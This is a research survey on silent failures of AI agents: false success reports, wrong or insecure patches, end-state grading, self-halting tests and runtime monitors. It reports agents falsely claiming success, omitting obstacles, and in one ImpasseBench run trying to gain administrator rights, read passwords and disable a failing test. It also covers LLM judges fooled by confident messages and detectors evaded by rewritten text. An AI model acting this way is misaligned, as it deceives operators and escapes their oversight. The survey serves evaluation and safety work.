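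Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened, so Advani excluded them. The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

This percentage excludes 1,042 runs of the same two designs that stopped without writing a status. Counting them as failures lowers the share of false successes to about 49%, close to the figures for the airline and the shop. But software can easily detect an empty status field, so these runs are not silent failures.

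Agents falsely claimed success most often on tasks that required little visible action. Among failures where the agent reported a status, false successes made up 94.5% on the music app and 65.2% on the shopping app, where many tasks require an order or a payment. The share was also higher on easy tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest ones (70.1%). Many of the agents that falsely claimed success on easy tasks had probably stopped too soon. They made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

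### Why LLM judges miss false successes

Companies often monitor agents with an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges on about 95 false successes and 105 real ones from tau2-bench. The highest AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, and it came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's last message.

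Confident language seems to mislead judges much as it misleads customers. In a set of runs that had all failed, three of the judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent ended by claiming completion than when it ended by admitting failure. Such judges therefore favor an agent that hides a failure over one that admits it.

Removing the closing message helped only a little and made one judge, DeepSeek-R1, slightly worse, so the message can't be the whole explanation. A checklist of completion criteria didn't solve the problem either. When Advani added the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.632 and Llama 3.3's did not improve. The judges had both the required actions and the recorded ones to compare, but they made poor use of this information.

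A much simpler program did better. It counts the words and word pairs in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learns from labelled examples which of them accompany false success. On tasks not in its training data, its AUROC was 0.83, or 0.85 with an even simpler formula. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The word-counting classifier takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

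The classifier's main advantage is that it learned from runs whose outcome was known, while the judges relied on a general impression of what finished work looks like. The labelling may also have helped, because a false success contains a completion phrase by definition, while a real success need not. Advani found that neither removing the classifier's 30 most useful phrases nor hiding the last message changed its score much. But in the first of these checks, and apparently in the second, runs of the same task appeared in both training and test data, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the tasks on which agents often fail.

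Advani also estimated how useful each method would be if humans reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious. The classifier found 72% of the false successes, and 50% of its flags were right. The best judge found 13%, and 58% of its flags were right. The 50% and 58% aren't comparable, because almost half of the runs in the judge's test set were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. If the judge's test set had the same share of false successes as the classifier's, only about 11% of the judge's flags would be right.

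On AppWorld, a classifier that saw only the sequence of calls to the apps scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54. This gap is weak evidence that the classifier is better, because the two were doing different tasks. The AppWorld data contained only failed runs, so the classifier separated false successes from failures the agent reported, which the status field already does. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always "no". A perfect judge that gave this answer with equal confidence for every run would score only 0.5.

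The classifiers may also fail in a new setting, because they depend on the vocabulary of the runs they were trained on. When Advani trained them on the airline and tested them on the shop, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.83 but made a more flexible classifier worse. The classifiers did better on runs from an unfamiliar model, with an average AUROC of about 0.9.

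A change in writing style could also defeat these detectors. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, which turned them into false successes. The classifier gave only ten of the 50 a probability above 50% of being false successes.

### Wrong patches that look finished

A coding agent implicitly claims success when it submits a *patch*, a set of changes to a program's code. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured how often that claim is true. Four models made five attempts at each of 50 real bug reports from five open-source Python projects. The reports came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs each project's tests on the agent's patch. The fourth column of the table shows the share of runs that ended in a wrong patch, which is the difference between the two columns before it.

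| Model | Runs with a patch submitted | Runs that passed the tests | Runs with a wrong patch | Tasks with five wrong patches | Silent semantic failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 32% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 81% | 33 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 20% | 4 | 16% |

An operator who only counts submitted patches would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs. Many of Gemini's failures were easy to notice. In all five runs of one task, about saving a chart with a movable legend, it reread the same files until it reached the 250-step limit and submitted nothing.

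Mehta uses *silent semantic failure* for a task on which an agent submits a patch in all five runs and none of them passes the tests. The rate in the last column is

5 × (tasks with five wrong patches) / (all runs that did not fix the bug).

GPT-5 failed all five runs on 19 tasks, which account for 95 of its 139 failed runs, a rate of 68%. The rate doesn't count every silent failure. All 139 failures looked like finished work, because GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run. The other 44 were on tasks that GPT-5 solved at least once, where running the agent again could have produced a patch that passed the tests.

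The wrong patches often shared the same mistake. In one task, the Astropy library silently converted a certain kind of table column to another type. The correct four-line fix removed the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in future. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and took only seven steps.

A model's wrong patches for the same task had an average text overlap of 0.18 to 0.39, which is too low to support Mehta's description of them as nearly identical. The overlap between patches from different tasks was 0.01, but two attempts to fix the same bug should resemble each other more than fixes for unrelated bugs. In three of the four models, the wrong patches were also no more alike than that model's patches in general, if both comparisons use the same measure. Similarity between patches is therefore not in itself a sign that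 they are wrong. The results do show that repeated wrong patches can agree as well as right ones do, as with the self-consistent errors that semantic entropy misses.

Switching models would have helped on some tasks but not others. On eight of the 50 tasks, no model succeeded in any run, while 16 tasks caused a silent semantic failure in only one model. Mehta thinks the obvious reading of some bug reports suggests the wrong fix. Mehta also acknowledges that the test suites are imperfect, so some tests may reject a reasonable solution.

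Mehta also tried two prompts that apply before the agent's first edit. The first required the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan. This changed the share of runs that passed the tests from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. The second required GPT-5 to write and run a failing test, and its pass rate was 44.0%. This prompt helped with isolated bugs and reduced silent semantic failures from 19 to 16, but GPT-5's pass rate fell by 8 and 10 points in two projects with complex code. Neither prompt gave the agent new information about the bug, so an agent that had misread the bug report could state its misreading as a plan or write a test for it.

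Short runs were slightly more likely to be silent failures, but the correlation of −0.26 is too weak for an operator to rely on. Mehta traces the wrong patches to a general bias towards acting, which also led agents to edit code where the bug had already been fixed.

### Code that passes its tests but is insecure

A patch can pass every test and still be unsafe. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a program that ran a system command containing text typed by a user. An attacker could type a second command, and the program would run that too. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless text.

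Bai and colleagues ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks that called for secure code or the repair of a known vulnerability. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers put each patch through four checks:

1. Does the code parse without syntax errors?
2. Does it pass the available functional checks, including any tests that come with the task?
3. Does a security scanner called Bandit find a serious weakness?
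4. Does a scoring rule find signs that an attacker could exploit it, such as user input near a dangerous call?

A patch that passed the first two checks but failed the third or fourth was a candidate for silent failure. The 1,030 valid runs produced 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170 of them (16.5% of valid runs). In 39 of the 170, the agent had attempted a relevant but incomplete defence.

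The 16.5% figure is not an estimate of how common such failures are in practice, because the researchers chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular patterns. It may also be too low for these tasks, since nobody reviewed vulnerabilities that both the scanner and the scoring rule had missed. A second researcher independently classified 35 cases, with an inter-rater kappa of 0.71.

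| Type of failure | Confirmed cases | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | The agent leaves a dangerous call in place |
| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | The agent adds a new weakness, such as a secret key written into the code |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | The agent adds a defence that an attacker can get around |

Inadequate defences had the highest average exploitability score, 17.7 compared with 10.7 for omissions, though the score is a rough rule of thumb. They are also dangerous because a reviewer who sees one may assume that somebody has dealt with the problem.

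Four of the frameworks divide the work between several copies of the model with different roles. In one task, the planner broke the job into reading a file and formatting a reply but didn't mention that users should have access only to files in one folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it matched the plan. Reviewers rarely flagged the weakness in the confirmed cases. This doesn't measure how often reviewers catch such problems, because a weakness that a reviewer caught and the engineer fixed would not be among the confirmed cases.

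Using several frameworks gave little protection. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same kind of vulnerability in the code, which accounts for 107 of the 170 cases. The shared model is one likely reason, but the frameworks also received the same task descriptions, and the study can't separate the two effects.

### Grading by the end state

The most direct way to find a false success is to ignore the agent's message and inspect what it changed. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes how Microsoft's ThinkingBox grades agents on the records they leave behind in office tasks such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims.

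Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, explain how it works. Each of the 507 tasks starts with a fresh copy of a company's databases, a written policy and a simulated customer who reveals some facts only when asked. When the conversation ends, the software extracts every change the agent made and runs a set of checks, c₁ to cₘ, each of which gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The result is their product,

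V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ,

so a single failed check makes the whole run a failure. For a partial refund, the checks might require that the right order has changed, that a refund exists, and that no other customer's record is different. The agent can reach this state by any route.

Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and passed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, averaged 57.4% but passed only 17.6% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time.

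Opus 5 handled nearly half of the tasks dependably and succeeded in about 36% of its runs on the others. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass 20 runs in a row only 0.03% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B passed some runs and failed others on about 78% of the tasks, so a single successful trial is weak evidence that it will succeed again. In the coding experiment, by contrast, most tasks had the same result in all five runs.

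Many of the failed runs made valid changes to the database and ended with no error to alert an operator, but not all of them were false successes. Only 30 tasks also check the agent's final message, such as for required disclosures or consistency with what the agent did. On the other 477, an agent that admits it couldn't issue a refund fails just like one that falsely claims it did. To measure false success, a tester has to compare the end state with the agent's message, as Advani did.

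An agent can also reach the correct end state through improper steps, such as issuing a refund without first checking the customer's identity. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27–78% of the runs counted as successes on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench.

Operators rarely have this kind of ground truth in daily use, but developers can use end-state checks to train agents before release. In *ThinkingBox*, Jaloza (2026) describes reinforcement learning with the end state as the reward, and Li, Ko and colleagues report that agents trained this way became competitive with leading models on their benchmark. This reward gives the agent no credit for a convincing message, but on most tasks it gives none for admitting failure either. It therefore trains agents to finish the work, but not to report honestly when they can't.

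### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent can also mislead without making a false statement. Suppose a manager asks for a spending summary from 12 monthly files, but the June file is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 and presents the total without mentioning the gap, an end-state check might only confirm that the report exists.

An agent can behave better than its predecessor and still report its work less completely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

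OpenAI treats the problem as a form of deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The card for an earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, lists tests for "Coding Deception" and a "Broken Search Tool". Later that month, Mariella Moon's Engadget article *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had cancelled the release because the model didn't meet safety standards.

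OpenAI reports that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. As with faulty tools, instructions seem to help when the agent has seen a sign of the problem, such as an error message. An agent that has misread a bug report usually sees no such sign, which may be why Mehta's prompts had so little effect.

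## Testing whether an agent stops itself

An agent that can't finish a task has to stop before it can report the failure honestly. *Self-halting* is an agent's own decision to stop a task before completing it and to report why. Abstaining on a question changes nothing in the world, but an agent that halts has usually acted already. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database leaves the records split between the old database and the new one.

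Errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake in only 82% of runs (0.99²⁰).

Some software stops agents by fixed rules, but developers have to write those rules for each task. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) lists many agent frameworks in which the model's own output influences whether a run continues. In those frameworks, a model's misjudgment of the task can also affect whether the run stops.

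### When to take the next step

Let a step be worth V if it goes right and cost C if it goes wrong, and let stopping be worth nothing. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of taking the step is

pV − (1 − p)C.

This is positive only if p exceeds C / (V + C). For a step that gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 200 if it fails, the threshold is 200/210, or about 95%. Setting V to one point gives the threshold for abstaining on a question.

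Applying this rule one step at a time can mislead. Suppose the agent earns the 10 only after completing all 20 steps, and the first mistake costs 200 and ends the task. Each step has a 99% chance of success, well above the threshold. But the whole task is worth 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 200, or about −28, on average, so the agent shouldn't start it. It should compare the threshold with its chance of completing all the remaining steps, which is high enough only when four or fewer remain.

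*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a one-step threshold and an optimal threshold for when an agent should hand its task to a stronger model. In its simulations, the two thresholds differed, and the method failed when the agent's estimate of its own success was poorly calibrated.

### Instructions to quit

Agents rarely receive values for V and C, so researchers have tested whether a general instruction makes them stop at sensible points. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 12 models on the 144 scenarios of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and patient records. The user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a certain note, but the note contains two addresses.

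Each model received three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. The second told the agent that it could quit at any time. The third required it to quit in four situations, such as when it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. This prompt also told the agent to continue if a safe action was available. A researcher who didn't know the benchmark wrote these instructions.

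Permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. In the Bitcoin scenario, an agent with permission to quit noticed the two addresses but sent the money to the first one. With explicit instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, explicit instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
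|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | −0.01 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 1.15 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | +0.03 | 1% |

Safety improved by an average of 0.64 for the six commercial models and 0.15 for the six open ones. GPT-5 rarely quit but was the safest model under the baseline prompt, so a low quit rate isn't necessarily a fault.

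Simulated tools let researchers test dangerous situations without harming anyone. They can show what an agent tries to do when a tool gives a plausible reply, but not how a real bank's software would respond. The grading is a bigger problem. Qwen3-32B simulated the tools, graded the runs and was one of the models under test. Under its grading instructions, a justified quit earned 3 points for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Even quitting a simple, harmless task earned 1 point for helpfulness, about the same as the average of 1.01 under the baseline prompt. The 0.03 loss in helpfulness is therefore weak evidence that users would lose little useful work. ToolEmu builds every scenario around a risk, so the study could not measure how often the instructions to quit would interrupt harmless tasks.

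### Bugs that are already fixed

An agent should sometimes stop before changing anything. Mehta tested this by applying the correct fix to ten bugs and then giving agents the original bug reports. An agent should have found that the bug was gone and submitted an empty patch. In 50 runs per model, the four models each changed the already correct code in 60–90% of runs. Only GPT-5 submitted an empty patch with any regularity, in 40% of its runs.

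The probe was small, and it counted any submitted change as a mistake, even though adding a test for a fixed bug can be useful. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) used 200 already-fixed bugs and did not count changes to tests, comments or documentation. The five models tested still made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of cases. The next table shows how often two of them correctly left the code alone under different instructions.

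| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug helped only when the prompt also presented making no change as an acceptable result. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more reasoning effort had no significant effect.

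The best instruction mostly made the agents less willing to act. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks in which an attempted fix for the bug was wrong or incomplete. With only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the best instruction, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Under both prompts, each model left badly fixed code alone at least as often as correctly fixed code. The results give no sign that the agents could tell a good fix from a bad one, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

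A user's mistaken complaint can also make an agent change working code. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents edited source files after more than half of such complaints. Having the agent record what it had tested before replying cut unnecessary edits by 38–60%. On one model, an agent given rules to stand firm left the code unchanged after 54–70% of valid bug reports, while an agent that recorded what it had tested attempted a fix for all 11. The record separates finished parts of the work from unfinished ones, which gives the agent a reason to treat mistaken and valid complaints differently.

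### Tasks the agent cannot complete

A task may also need something the agent doesn't have. To create such tasks, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran three strong models on each of a set of solvable tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run of that task had used. Human reviewers confirmed that about 94% of a sample of the altered tasks were impossible.

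Before starting, nine models had to judge whether each of 1,036 altered tasks was feasible. They wrongly chose to continue in between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of cases. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor lowered the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. But this measure covers only impossible tasks, so a model that always refused to start would get a perfect score. The test also doesn't show whether an agent can recognise an obstacle that appears partway through a task.

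*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) creates such obstacles by leaving out information that the agent can get only by asking a person. With complete information, models solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide when to ask, they solved 4–24%. The benchmark also penalises unnecessary questions, because an agent that asks 50 questions per task is slower than a person working alone.

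*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ImpasseBench, the most detailed test of whether an agent stops midway. The benchmark uses 102 coding tasks and 12 kinds of obstacle, six of which only outside help can remove. For each run, software marks the step at which the agent has seen enough to know that it needs help.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder it did not have permission to change. By step 5, the system had denied the agent's edit, shown that the administrator owned the folder and denied the agent's request to change the permissions. The agent still tried to gain administrator rights, tried to read protected passwords and disabled the failing test. It stopped only at the 80-step limit.

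Chen and colleagues ran eight models with and without a tool for handing the task to a person. The table covers obstacles that required outside help.

| Behaviour after the agent had enough evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
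| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents had enough evidence in 98.6% of runs without the tool, after an average of 7.5 steps. In those runs, they could also have stopped honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified. The tool came with instructions on when to use it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instructions.

Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. This is partly expected, since an agent has little reason to guess a password before the system refuses it access. Still, if the agent had stopped as soon as it had that evidence, it would have made none of these requests.

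The tool also caused some needless halts. In ten runs, agents gave up with no changes saved even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Qwen3-Coder-30B used the handover tool in only 19.7% of runs with a lasting obstacle. On a separate set of tasks, Chen and colleagues had the harness remind the model to review its position after a pattern of refused actions. The handover rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. After each handover, the test software removed the obstacle and let the agent continue. The share of blocked tasks it solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%, so stopping to ask for help can increase the work an agent completes. Its success on tasks without an obstacle barely changed.

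### Loops and futile reasoning

Some futile runs are easy to detect because the agent repeats itself. Mehta's loop detector flags a run if the same sequence of three commands repeats at least three times. It caught all five tasks on which Gemini never submitted a patch and raised no false alarms on Claude or GPT-5. But a rule that flags runs of more than 245 steps caught four of those five tasks, and a run that submits no patch is easy to recognise as a failure anyway. The detector reduces wasted computing but doesn't catch an agent that confidently submits a wrong patch.

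Repetition also becomes a less useful sign as tasks get harder. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied models on an arithmetic puzzle that asks for an expression with a given value, using a given set of numbers. They call reasoning *futile* when a model keeps working on a problem beyond its ability and produces a wrong answer. They found three patterns:

- **Specious reasoning**, which looks coherent but contains a subtle error, made up 57–68% of futile attempts.
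- **Endless generation**, in which the model keeps trying new combinations, made up 30–40%.
- **Repetition** of the same steps fell from 13% to 2% as the puzzles got harder.

In one plausible but wrong solution, the model used the number 6 twice and then wrote that it had used each number once. Neither a loop detector nor a step limit would catch this.

The models almost never admitted they couldn't solve a puzzle unless instructed to. Even with that instruction, among the hardest puzzles, Qwen3-32B declined only about 30% of those it usually got wrong, and about 10% of those it usually got right. It used two to three times as many tokens on futile attempts as on justified refusals, so stopping when it should would also save computation.

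### Training agents to stop

Guan and colleagues then trained models with the same rewards as TruthRL: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The models refused so rarely that they could learn little about refusing from the reward alone, so the researchers turned failed attempts into examples of stopping. They kept the reasoning up to the final answer, replaced the answer with a refusal and a summary of progress, and gave this version a reward of 0.

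The *futile rate* is the share of unsolved puzzles on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing. For Qwen3-14B, training lowered it from 79% to 1%, and accuracy rose from 63% to 67%. On Sudoku, which was not in the training data, the futile rate fell only from 80% to 36%, and accuracy dropped from 51% to 45%. The model learned something about its limits that carried over to Sudoku, but much of the improvement was specific to the training task.

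Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* why such training can go wrong. They give a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, so attempting the task is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds c. Setting c to C / (V + C) reproduces the stopping rule. But in several experiments, models trained with ordinary methods ended up always choosing the fallback. Once a model almost always falls back, it produces too few successes for training to reinforce.

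Their remedy is to maximise

(1 − c) · log(chance of success) + c · log(1 − chance of error).

The first logarithm falls steeply as successes become rare, which gives the model a continuing incentive to attempt the task. The drawback is that when the model's attempts succeed with a probability p below c, the formula is highest if it still attempts a share (1 − c) / (1 − p) of such tasks. If p is 0.2 and c is 0.8, the model should attempt a quarter of them, although under the stopping rule it would attempt none.

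On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the share of problems the model got wrong from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. Even so, at least a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong.

Arora and colleagues also tested Minesweeper, in which uncovering a mine ends the game. With c at 0.5, the trained model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Its errors were concentrated late in the game. When a win became unlikely, stopping safely earned it no reward, while a gamble might still succeed. The experiments did not include coding agents or other long tasks with tools.

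### Designing a test of halting

A sound test needs matched tasks that start the same way, some with a reason to stop and some without. For example, an agent might have to copy 500 customer records to a new database and delete each original afterwards. In the normal version, every copy is complete. In the faulty version, the new database starts cutting off long addresses after record 200. In a third version, the database rejects one copy but accepts it on the second attempt, so the agent should retry and carry on.

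The tester decides in advance what counts as enough evidence to stop, for example reading back a shortened address, and then scores six things.

| Measure | How to score it | Example of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed halts | Share of runs with a reason to stop in which the agent never stops | It moves all 500 records and reports success |
| Needless halts | Share of runs without a reason to stop in which the agent stops | It gives up after one rejected copy |
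| Delay | Steps between having enough evidence and stopping | It reads a shortened address at record 201 and stops after record 230 |
| Harm before stopping | Damage to the environment, counted before and after the evidence appeared | Up to 30 damaged addresses, with the originals deleted |
| State left behind | Whether somebody can undo or resume the work | There is no list of the 230 records it moved |
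| Quality of the report | Whether it covers the obstacle, finished and unfinished work, and the help needed | It mentions the database fault but not the damaged addresses |

An evaluation should report missed and needless halts together, because an agent can eliminate missed halts by always stopping and needless ones by never stopping. Their relative importance depends on how common faults are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have a reason to stop, and an agent misses 20% of those and halts needlessly on 10% of the rest. It then makes 10 missed halts and 95 needless ones. If the penalty is 200 for each missed halt and 10 for each needless one, the total is 2,950. The total would be 10,000 for an agent that never stopped and 9,500 for one that always stopped.

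Testers should inspect the database to measure harm and the remaining state, since an agent's account of them may be incomplete. They should also place faults early in some tasks and late in others, in case agents take more risks near the end, as the Minesweeper model did.

The handover report needs its own score because an agent can stop on time and still write a poor report. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra graded 3,149 handover reports. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. Kimi K2.5 handed over 82.0% of tasks with a lasting obstacle, but only 52.7% of its reports contained enough information for somebody to act on. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the models tested, although it did not see which model had written each report.

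### When stopping is dangerous

The stopping rule assumed that stopping costs nothing. If stopping costs S, the agent should continue when pV − (1 − p)C is greater than −S, which means when

p > (C − S) / (V + C).

With V at 10 and C at 200, the threshold for continuing falls from 95% to 71% if stopping does 50 units of harm, and to 5% if it does 190. If stopping is at least as harmful as the worst mistake, the agent should continue however low its chance of success.

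ToolEmu's tools include an emergency dispatch system and traffic controls. An agent that quits while sending an ambulance may leave the caller without one, unless a person or another system takes over. Such a service has to be fail-operational, so its testers should measure how long a handover takes and whether anybody accepts it. Bonagiri and colleagues' grading instructions give a justified quit full marks for safety and include no check on whether help arrived.

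Stopping can also become more harmful as a task progresses. The agent can stop without consequences before it copies its first record. If it stops between creating an invoice in the new database and deleting the old one, the customer may pay twice. The best time to raise doubts is therefore before the first step the agent can't undo. After that step, it may need to finish or reverse the current operation before it stops.

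In one of Arora and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a maze can either reach the goal or go back to a safe square, and it fails if it hits a wall or runs out of time. To stop safely, it has to turn back while it still has enough steps to reach the safe square. The researchers made that square easy to reach, but a real task may have no such place. They acknowledge that choosing an appropriate fallback can be difficult.

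### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers' written rules can help a tester decide what an agent should do. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of desired model behaviour. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

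Parts of OpenAI's revised Model Spec are relevant to halting. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a new principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

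Accepting a stop command is a different ability from deciding to stop. An agent could obey every command to halt and still work for 39 steps on a task it can't complete if nobody is watching to stop it. Deciding to stop depends on the model's judgment about consequences, and written examples matter for that judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the spec's new examples for having obvious answers that don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A half-finished database transfer is a difficult case because both continuing and stopping can do damage. To grade such a case, a tester has to specify how much damage each choice would do, since a general principle leaves that open.

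## Checking outputs against rules while the system runs

A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks a component's inputs and outputs against stated rules while the component operates. It can stop an agent that doesn't stop itself, or overrule a component that can't stop, such as an image classifier. It needs only a rule that good outputs always satisfy, so it works without access to the model's internals or the right answers. For example, SilentGuard checks that two counts add up to a total. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes FAME, which builds monitors for components such as a car's vision system.

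### From a requirement to a running check

"Detect pedestrians reliably" gives a program nothing to check. Yang and Wang restate the requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⟹ F[0,0.1](conf > 0.8))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment |
| dist < 30 | The object is less than 30 metres away |
| ∧ | And |
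| is_ped | The detector has labelled the object a pedestrian |
| ⟹ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true too |
| F[0,0.1] | At some point within the next 0.1 seconds |
| conf > 0.8 | The detector's confidence is above 0.8 |

In words, whenever the detector labels an object less than 30 metres away as a pedestrian, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. A shorter dip in confidence doesn't break the rule.

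FAME compiles the formula into a small program that stores only the recent readings the rule needs. For each new reading, the program checks whether the car's vision system has broken the rule and by what margin. A violation triggers a fallback that engineers have verified separately, such as making a controlled emergency stop, switching to a simpler backup controller, or slowing down and alerting the driver. In Yang and Wang's test, the monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the vision system.

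### What the FAME test measured

Yang and Wang tested FAME in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, a neural network that finds and labels objects in camera images. They used a related rule that required the network's confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while an object labelled as a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead.

The test used 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 hard ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed silently in 31 of the hard scenarios, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5%). With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, so the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is 3.6%.

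In one detected failure, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, low sun blinded the camera and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor detected that a tracked person had vanished without leaving the area.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because Yang and Wang counted failures with the same rule that the monitor checks. If a failure means breaking the rule, a correctly built monitor can't raise a false alarm. The clean record in ordinary scenarios mainly shows that the network seldom broke the rule there. The count also leaves out errors that the rule doesn't cover, such as placing a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

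In both missed failures, the network labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applies only to objects labelled as pedestrians, so these outputs satisfied it. By the stated counting method, they shouldn't have counted as failures, so the count must have used other information, such as the simulator's record of who was there.

The network also satisfies the rule if it never detects a person who is present. The monitor caught the failure in the low sun because the network had detected the pedestrian before the glare began. If the pedestrian had stepped out during the glare, the monitor would have had no earlier detection to track and would have missed the failure.

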